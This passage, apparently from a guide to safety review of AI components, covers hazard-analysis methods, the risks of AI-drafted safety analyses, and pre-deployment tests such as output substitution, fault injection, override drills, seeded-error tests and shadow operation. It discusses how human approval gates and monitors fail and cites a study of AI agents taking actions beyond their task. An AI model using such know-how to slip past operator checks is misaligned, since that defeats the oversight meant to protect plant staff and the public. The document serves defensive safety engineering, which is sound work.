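Most evidence about review methods comes from studies in which analysts apply several of them to one design and compare the results. Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that in such comparisons STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software and didn't require any part to break. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified the cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money. But they developed and teach the method, so studies by others carry more weight.

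In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but STPA also took them longer. This conflicts with the handbook's claim about cost, although experienced analysts might be faster. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

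Sulaman and colleagues found less difference in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), concluding that the two methods gave similar results on the same forward-collision system for cars. One explanation is that careful engineers using FMEA look beyond broken parts. If they also ask what happens when the software sends a wrong command, they examine many of the same problems they would with STPA.

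The analyst may therefore matter as much as the method. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on safety engineering, Siddique (2026) expects five experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees for the same system, because they break it down differently and draw on different experience. The paper does not measure how much the trees would differ. If they differ a lot, a study with one team for each method cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team.

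A more basic objection to these comparisons is that finding more scenarios does not make a design safer. Analysts can turn one problem into five by wording it differently. A long list takes time to work through, and engineers may spend that time on trivial scenarios and neglect a serious one. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it does not show which scenarios to fix first. Following designs into service and comparing their accident rates would give better evidence, but serious accidents are rare and no two designs are alike.

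Supporters of STPA can reply that engineers cannot protect against a scenario nobody has thought of, and that probabilities are only as good as the assumptions behind them, as the safety calculation for MCAS showed. Both replies are sound, but they support STPA as a way to find problems without showing that it leads to safer plants. For the same reason, a reviewer should not accept the number of scenarios as proof of a thorough analysis. Knowing what the designers changed because of the analysis is more useful.

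The cases with an unknown accident suggest that researchers could compare methods more fairly by giving analysts a design with known flaws and counting how many they find. The reactor's two omitted facts could be used for such a test. A team that listed 20 scenarios and found the inhibited trip would then score higher than one that listed 200 and missed it.

### When AI helps with the safety analysis

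Engineers have begun to use large language models to draft these analyses, and Siddique reports that some vendors promise to cut the work of certification by 60 to 80 per cent. The studies Siddique cites are less encouraging, though newer models may do better. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of a model's responses on hazards. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on a method that uses guidewords, and only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that an expert had to correct about half the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated for an STPA.

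Siddique is more concerned about hazards missing from an AI-drafted list than about wrong entries, which an expert can correct. The paper uses the term *competence shadow* for the narrowing of engineers' search for hazards, and describes four ways it can arise. The AI's draft sets the categories in which engineers think. Checking the draft takes time they could have spent looking for hazards it omits. Engineers doubt a hazard that only they have noticed. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the whole analysis.

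A model given only the designers' summary of the reactor could produce a plausible list of stuck valves and faulty thermometers. An engineer might check every item and approve the list without opening the control logic, which contains the inhibition.

In this argument, it matters whether the engineer looks for problems before or after reading the AI's list. As a rough example, suppose a plant has 100 serious problems, of which an engineer working alone would find 70 and the AI would find 50. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 85. Now suppose the engineer reads the AI's list first, and that framing, lost time and self-doubt each reduce the engineer's chance of finding a problem by a fifth. The engineer then finds about 36 problems instead of 70 (70 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Together they find about 68, slightly fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

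The result depends on the size of those reductions, which nobody has measured for safety analysis. By Siddique's own estimate, engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking the AI's output. Siddique defines quality as the share of all safety problems that the analysis finds, but accepts that nobody can know the full set before a system is in use. Engineers therefore cannot check the paper's formulas directly on a real project.

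The evidence for the underlying mechanism is better. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants were not safety engineers, but the result is consistent with the experiments on physicians and nursing students, who also did worse with misleading advice.

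Siddique recommends keeping the engineers' reasoning separate from the AI's. The engineers can complete their own analysis and then ask the AI to look for gaps, or they and the AI can work independently while a lead analyst combines the results. A third option is to limit the AI to formatting and cross-checking against standards. For the reactor, the reviewer could finish the authority and mode tables from the original drawings before opening any AI-generated list. This uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, but the AI's list can then only add to what the reviewer has already found.

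## Testing a design before deployment

Six tests can provide evidence, before a system goes into service, on questions that a review of the design documents can't answer, such as how long an operator takes to react and how many wrong recommendations the operator lets through. The reviewer should write down the pass criterion for each test in advance, because a team that sees the results first can usually find a reason to accept them.

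Suppose the designers of the invented reactor have acted on the paper review. The high-temperature trip now stays on whenever the AI tool is running, and it follows the majority of three thermometers. A cumulative cap prevents the tool from reducing the cooling flow below 50 per cent. The trip still opens the same valve that the tool adjusts, because the designers want test results before they pay for a second valve.

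### Output substitution

Testers replace the AI component with a program that can send anything the interface accepts. They don't need to know how often the AI makes mistakes, because they assume it has made the worst one possible.

At the reactor, the program first sends single outputs, such as the largest cut, the largest increase, a negative flow, a blank message and a recommendation that arrives ten minutes late. It then sends the largest cut repeatedly. The testers also try to exploit resets, for instance by sending a cut, a small increase and another cut, in case the increase restarts the count towards the cumulative cap. A test of single MCAS commands on the 737 MAX would not have shown how the commands added up after each reset. A script accepts every recommendation, so the result doesn't depend on an alert operator.

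The testers run all this on a simulated vessel connected to the plant's real control software, and record the lowest flow and the highest temperature. The design passes if the vessel stays at or below 150 °C in every sequence and in every mode in which the tool can run.

The revised design narrowly fails. Two accepted cuts take the flow from 60 to 50 per cent. Suppose the vessel then heats by 2.4 °C a minute, instead of the 2 °C the engineers assumed when they set the trip at 144 °C. The temperature peaks at 144 + (2.4 × 1.5) + 3 = 150.6 °C. Lowering the trip setting to 143 °C reduces the peak to 149.6 °C.

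Testers can rarely try every sequence of commands. If every ten minutes the tool could only hold the flow steady or raise or cut it by a fixed amount, there would be 3¹² = 531,441 sequences in two hours. A simulator that took one second for each would need about six days. Most interfaces allow far more choices, so testers use programs that search for the sequences that come closest to the limit. A search that finds no violation is evidence that the design is safe, but does not prove it.

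Bansal and colleagues used a simple form of output substitution to test their safety layer for self-driving cars in simulation. They recorded the AI's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, as if the AI had failed to see it. The car hit the obstacle in every run without the safety layer and in none with it. They ran each configuration only 10 times and assumed that all the sensors worked. The replayed commands represented a plausible mistake, but a harsher test would have made the car accelerate towards the obstacle.

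### Fault injection

Output substitution leaves the rest of the system working. In *fault injection*, testers deliberately break or corrupt a part, especially one that the AI component shares with a safeguard. Car engineers use this method under ISO 26262 to check safety mechanisms during development. Abboush (2025) explains in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* that they have to choose the fault's type, location and timing.

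At the reactor, testers would jam the cooling valve, freeze a thermometer at 140 °C and shut down the computer that runs the tool. The design passes if the vessel stays within its limit when any one shared part is broken, even while the substitute program sends its worst outputs. With one thermometer frozen, the other two outvote it and the trip works. With the valve jammed at 50 per cent, the trip has no effect at any setting, so the design fails and the plant needs the second valve. The testers should also make all three thermometers read low at once, as a shared calibration error would.

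*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) includes a survey of five conferences, which found that studies of AI-based systems often use *stuck-at* faults, in which a signal freezes at one value. These faults are easy to inject, but a slow drift may be harder for a monitor or an operator to notice.

Testers must also confirm that the fault took effect. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulations of AI-controlled robots performing six handling tasks. One fault delayed the commands to an arm, and another made the robot release an object before the receiver was ready. Their software checked each run for evidence that the fault had occurred. They obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations of task, controller and fault they tested. Without this check, they might have counted some of the other 11 as passes.

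In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule, so the pass criterion has to cover safety separately from task completion. The fault-selection method created dangerous situations about as often as simpler methods did, so its main advantages were wider coverage and better records.

The result of a test can depend on the details of the fault injected. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a self-driving car crossing a junction. In about half of them, they corrupted the information passing from the car's perception software to its controls, which roughly tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, but rotating it to the left made no significant difference. Faults with a probability of 50 per cent multiplied the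 odds by 8.5, while those with a probability of 1 or 5 per cent did not significantly increase them. A tester who tried only leftward rotations or low-probability faults might therefore have passed the car.

Nascimento and colleagues also measured the car's closest distance to other traffic, which fell on average from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. Testers can use this distance to detect a problem before it causes a collision. However, the distance fell almost as much with the rarest faults as with the most frequent ones. The injection software itself may have changed how the car drove, which testers could check by running the software without injecting faults.

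### Timed override drills

An override drill measures whether people can stop the component in time. The testers choose operators who represent the people who will run the plant, including inexperienced ones, and don't tell them what will go wrong. They then simulate a fault, with all the alarms it would set off, and time each operator from the first sign of trouble until the correction takes effect. This includes the time the machinery needs to respond after the operator acts.

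To pass, operators must respond within the time available. Suppose the reactor has a separate alarm at 136 °C in case the trip fails, and an emergency cooling supply that the operator can open. If the vessel heats up by 2.4 °C a minute, and the delay and overshoot are the same as for the trip, the operator has (150 − 136 − 3) ÷ 2.4 − 1.5 ≈ 3.1 minutes. Slow operators have to meet this limit too, so the design does not pass if one operator in ten takes five minutes, even if the average is two.

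Before the 737 MAX returned to service, four airline crews flew the redesigned aircraft in simulator evaluations. According to the FAA, these crews represented the range of pilots expected to fly it, and nobody told them which actions to take. The evaluations covered seven scenarios, including an angle-of-attack sensor with a 40-degree error, a sensor vane that broke off during take-off, and false trim commands from a flight computer. Boeing chose scenarios that crews would find hard to detect and manage, and the FAA accepted them. Unlike Boeing's original tests, these scenarios included the sensor failure itself.

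Each crew flew at least four of the seven scenarios. Session time was limited, and the organisers did not want crews to see several faults with similar effects. There may have been as few as 16 runs, or two or three per scenario, which is enough to reveal a common difficulty but not to estimate how often crews would fail. The FAA had some reason to accept a small sample. The redesign was meant to keep the aircraft safe regardless of how quickly the crew reacted, so the evaluations had to show that ordinary crews could manage the failures, not that almost every crew would act within seconds. Airline pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union also took part in a joint evaluation of the aircraft and its training, which ended at London Gatwick in September 2020.

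Another set of tests led the FAA to reject a proposed override, which it concluded would add more risk than it removed. Some foreign regulators had suggested that pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Six FAA pilots tried this in 42 simulator cases. All of them eventually managed it, but they could not do it with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and it distracted them too much from flying. One had to leave the seat and took a long time to find the breaker. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker also silenced the warning but created other hazards that were hard to notice.

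*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry group, reviews the lessons of the 737 MAX accidents. It recommends using representative pilots to test assumptions about crews, first for one system alone and then in combination with others on the flight deck. It also advises testers to look beyond the parts that a design change affects. The group found no official guidance on validating these assumptions in a structured way, although a US law passed after the accidents ordered an expert review of assumed response times.

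### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test checks whether operators catch wrong recommendations without the alarm they get in an override drill. Testers insert recommendations they know are wrong into the normal stream, make them look like the others, and measure what share the operators block. They also count how many correct recommendations the operators refuse. The software must keep any accepted error from reaching the valve.

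The block rate needed to pass depends on the safety case. If the designers rely on operators to stop 99 wrong recommendations in 100, the test has to support that figure. If the vessel stays safe even when operators accept every recommendation, a low block rate may waste water or spoil a batch but should not cause an accident.

The seeded errors should include outputs that draw attention to the wrong place. CASRA (2025), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which Huegli and colleagues tested 112 airport security officers. When an explosives detector raised a false alarm over one part of a bag, the officers were less likely to find a knife elsewhere in it. At the reactor, a harmless but unusual recommendation might similarly distract an operator from a failing pump.

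Reviewers should test the approval screen and settings that operators will actually use. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a trial in which participants saw permission prompts for actions that exceeded an AI agent's task. People who had written their own permission rules approved 67 per cent of these actions, compared with 40 and 46 per cent under the two other ways the software handled permissions. Those rules also determined which actions produced a prompt, so the comparison can't show that writing rules made people less careful.

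Airports run a seeded-error test called *threat image projection*. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer, or *screener*, reports it. It then tells the screener whether the threat was fictional. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The X-ray machines had no automated explosives detection, so the screeners were searching unaided rather than checking an AI's output. The method could still work for testing an approval gate.

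Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on the fictional images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on the images also did better in the covert tests, so the images measured a real skill. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the images. A plant should likewise treat its seeded block rate as an optimistic estimate.

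While scores were below 90 per cent, about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners. By the last six months, so many screeners scored close to the maximum that the same reliability took 189 images. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. A plant that reuses the same errors would have the same problem, so it needs to keep adding new ones.

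### Removal tests

A component can also gain authority because the staff can't work without it. An operator who can't run the plant by hand can refuse a single recommendation but can't practically switch off the tool. In a removal test, the testers switch it off, once with notice and once without warning in the middle of a task. They compare temperatures, product quality and workload with and without the tool. The design passes if the staff can keep the plant within its safety limits for as long as a repair might take.

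The FAA flew the 737 MAX with MCAS and the wider speed-trim system disabled, to confirm that it could still fly and land safely. In simulators, evaluators flew approaches to a stall, escapes from wind shear and other manoeuvres, both with MCAS working and with it failed. Using an interim version of the new software, they found no difference in handling between the MAX and the previous 737 in either condition.

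Pilots were unlikely to have lost skill by relying on MCAS, because it seldom acts, but operators who use a tool all day may lose practice over months. For such a tool, a removal test before deployment provides only a baseline, and the plant has to repeat the test once the tool is in service.

### Shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, the AI component receives live data and the system records its recommendations, but nobody acts on them. The operators should not see the recommendations either. Otherwise they might follow them, and the record would show agreement that the component itself had caused.

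Specialists then examine the cases where the tool and the operator differed, and a random sample of the rest. They should not know which choice came from the tool. This gives an estimate of how often the tool is wrong, which a log of approvals can't provide. The reviewer might require that the error rate stay below the figure the designers claimed and that no recommendation break a safety limit. The trial must also cover start-up, summer and winter, and every product the plant makes.

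A supplier's accuracy figures can't replace this trial. Zheng and colleagues point out that good benchmark results for a model don't show that the whole system will behave correctly or fail safely.

The main weakness of shadow operation is that the plant follows the operator, not the tool. If the tool recommends cutting the flow from 60 to 55 per cent and the operator leaves it at 60, the next recommendation starts from 60 again. The record might show the same harmless cut six times, although in service the flow would have kept falling until it reached the cumulative cap. Testers can find this drift by connecting the tool to a simulation that carries out each recommendation, but the result depends on how accurately the simulation represents the plant.

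### How many trials a test needs

A test with no failures can still leave a lot of doubt. If operators miss a share *m* of wrong recommendations, the chance that they miss none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials with no miss | The miss rate could still be as high as |
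|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If operators catch every error in 20 trials, they could still be missing one error in seven. Showing that they miss fewer than 5 per cent takes about 60 trials with no misses, or 93 with one. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the miss rate.

When a test produces both blocks and misses, the reviewer can calculate a range around the observed rate. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11.5 to 15.7 per cent. Blocking 3 of 20 commands would give almost the same rate, but with an interval from about 3 to 38 per cent.

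These formulas assume independent trials. Anthropic used one dangerous prompt per tester, which fits that assumption well, but a plant may have only three operators to test. Sixty trials with three operators provide less evidence than 60 trials with 60 operators, because a careful person tends to be careful each time. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of trials per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one person's results. With 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 60 trials are equivalent to about 12 or 13 independent ones.

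### Behaviour under observation

Operators in a test know somebody is watching and have not yet seen months of correct recommendations, so they may check carefully in the test and become careless a few weeks after deployment. This is a serious objection to any block rate or reaction time measured before deployment, although testers can reduce the problem.

*Longer sessions* give some habits time to form. In Anthropic's experiment, the block rate fell sharply as sessions went on, and a test that ended after ten prompts would have missed most of that decline. Test sessions should last as long as a normal working period, and at least until the block rate stops falling. The right length varies by job. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes during a session, according to *Measuring and Maintaining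 Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

In *blind seeding*, operators may know that errors will appear, but not when or which ones. It works only if the false items look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one in six projected images, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. It estimated that without these misaligned images, the miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. At a plant, operators might recognise a seeded recommendation because it arrives exactly on the hour.

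The proportion of errors also matters, because people are less likely to notice a target when targets are rare. A tester who inserts an error into one recommendation in ten can collect data quickly, but will probably measure a higher block rate than the plant will have in service. Using more operators, with one or two errors each, gives a more realistic result.

*Continued seeding in service* comes closest to answering the objection, because it measures operators after their habits have formed. The screeners at Buser's airport knew the software monitored them, but it did so for years, so it recorded their everyday behaviour. Airports also use the fictional images to keep screeners alert, since real bombs are rare.

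Suppose each reactor operator handles 40 recommendations a shift and the software plants errors in 3 per cent of them, an average of 1.2 per shift. Ten operators working about five shifts each would produce 60 trials. Comparing individual operators would require roughly 100 trials per person, or more than 80 shifts each. The software that intercepts accepted errors also becomes part of the safety case, because if it failed, the test could send a dangerous command to the valve.

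### Changes that require a new review

Test results apply to the system as it was during the test. The plant should decide in advance which changes will trigger a new review, because each change may look too small to justify one when it happens.

A change in authority, such as a larger cap, a new operating mode or broader permissions, calls for a new authority table and another round of output substitution. A change in staffing calls for a new override drill. Uber's removal of the second person from its test cars would have called for one. A change in prompt volume calls for a new seeded-error test, since operators who handled 40 recommendations a shift may check less carefully when they get 200. A new version of the AI model should go through shadow operation again, even if the supplier describes the update as minor. A fall in the block rate measured in service should also trigger a review,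 even if no one can identify a change that caused it.

### What tests cannot establish about rare events

Trials with people cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low. To claim that operators miss fewer than 1 wrong recommendation in 10,000, a plant would need about 30,000 trials without a miss. Shadow operation has a similar limit. If the tool makes a particular dangerous recommendation once in ten years on average, a three-month trial has about a 2.5 per cent chance of recording it.

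Designers can try to get around this by multiplying separately tested rates, such as the tool's error rate, the operators' miss rate and the trip's failure rate. A common-cause failure would make the product far too low. Simulation allows millions of runs, but only of conditions that somebody has thought to include.

Output substitution and fault injection are more useful here because they assume that the rare event has happened. If the vessel stays below 150 °C whatever the tool recommends, its safety does not depend on how often the tool is wrong. This conclusion still depends on an accurate plant model and working hardware, but engineers can inspect and maintain both. For severe accidents, a reviewer should therefore prefer a design that passes these two tests to one that relies on a high block rate.

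| How the component gains effective authority | Test most likely to expose it | Result that fails the design |
|---|---|---|
| It shares an actuator, sensor or computer with a safeguard | Fault injection | One fault leads to a hazard and disables the safeguard |
| Its permitted commands add up | Output substitution, repeated | A series of commands passes a safety limit |
| A safeguard is off in some mode, or the component's permissions can disable it | Output substitution in every mode, with the component's real account | The worst output takes effect unchecked |
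| Operators approve without checking | Seeded-error test | The block rate may be lower than the safety case requires |
| Operators can't act in time | Timed override drill | Slow operators exceed the available time |
| Staff can't work without it | Removal test | The plant leaves its limits when the tool is off |
| It is wrong more often than its designers claim | Shadow operation | The error rate exceeds the claimed figure |
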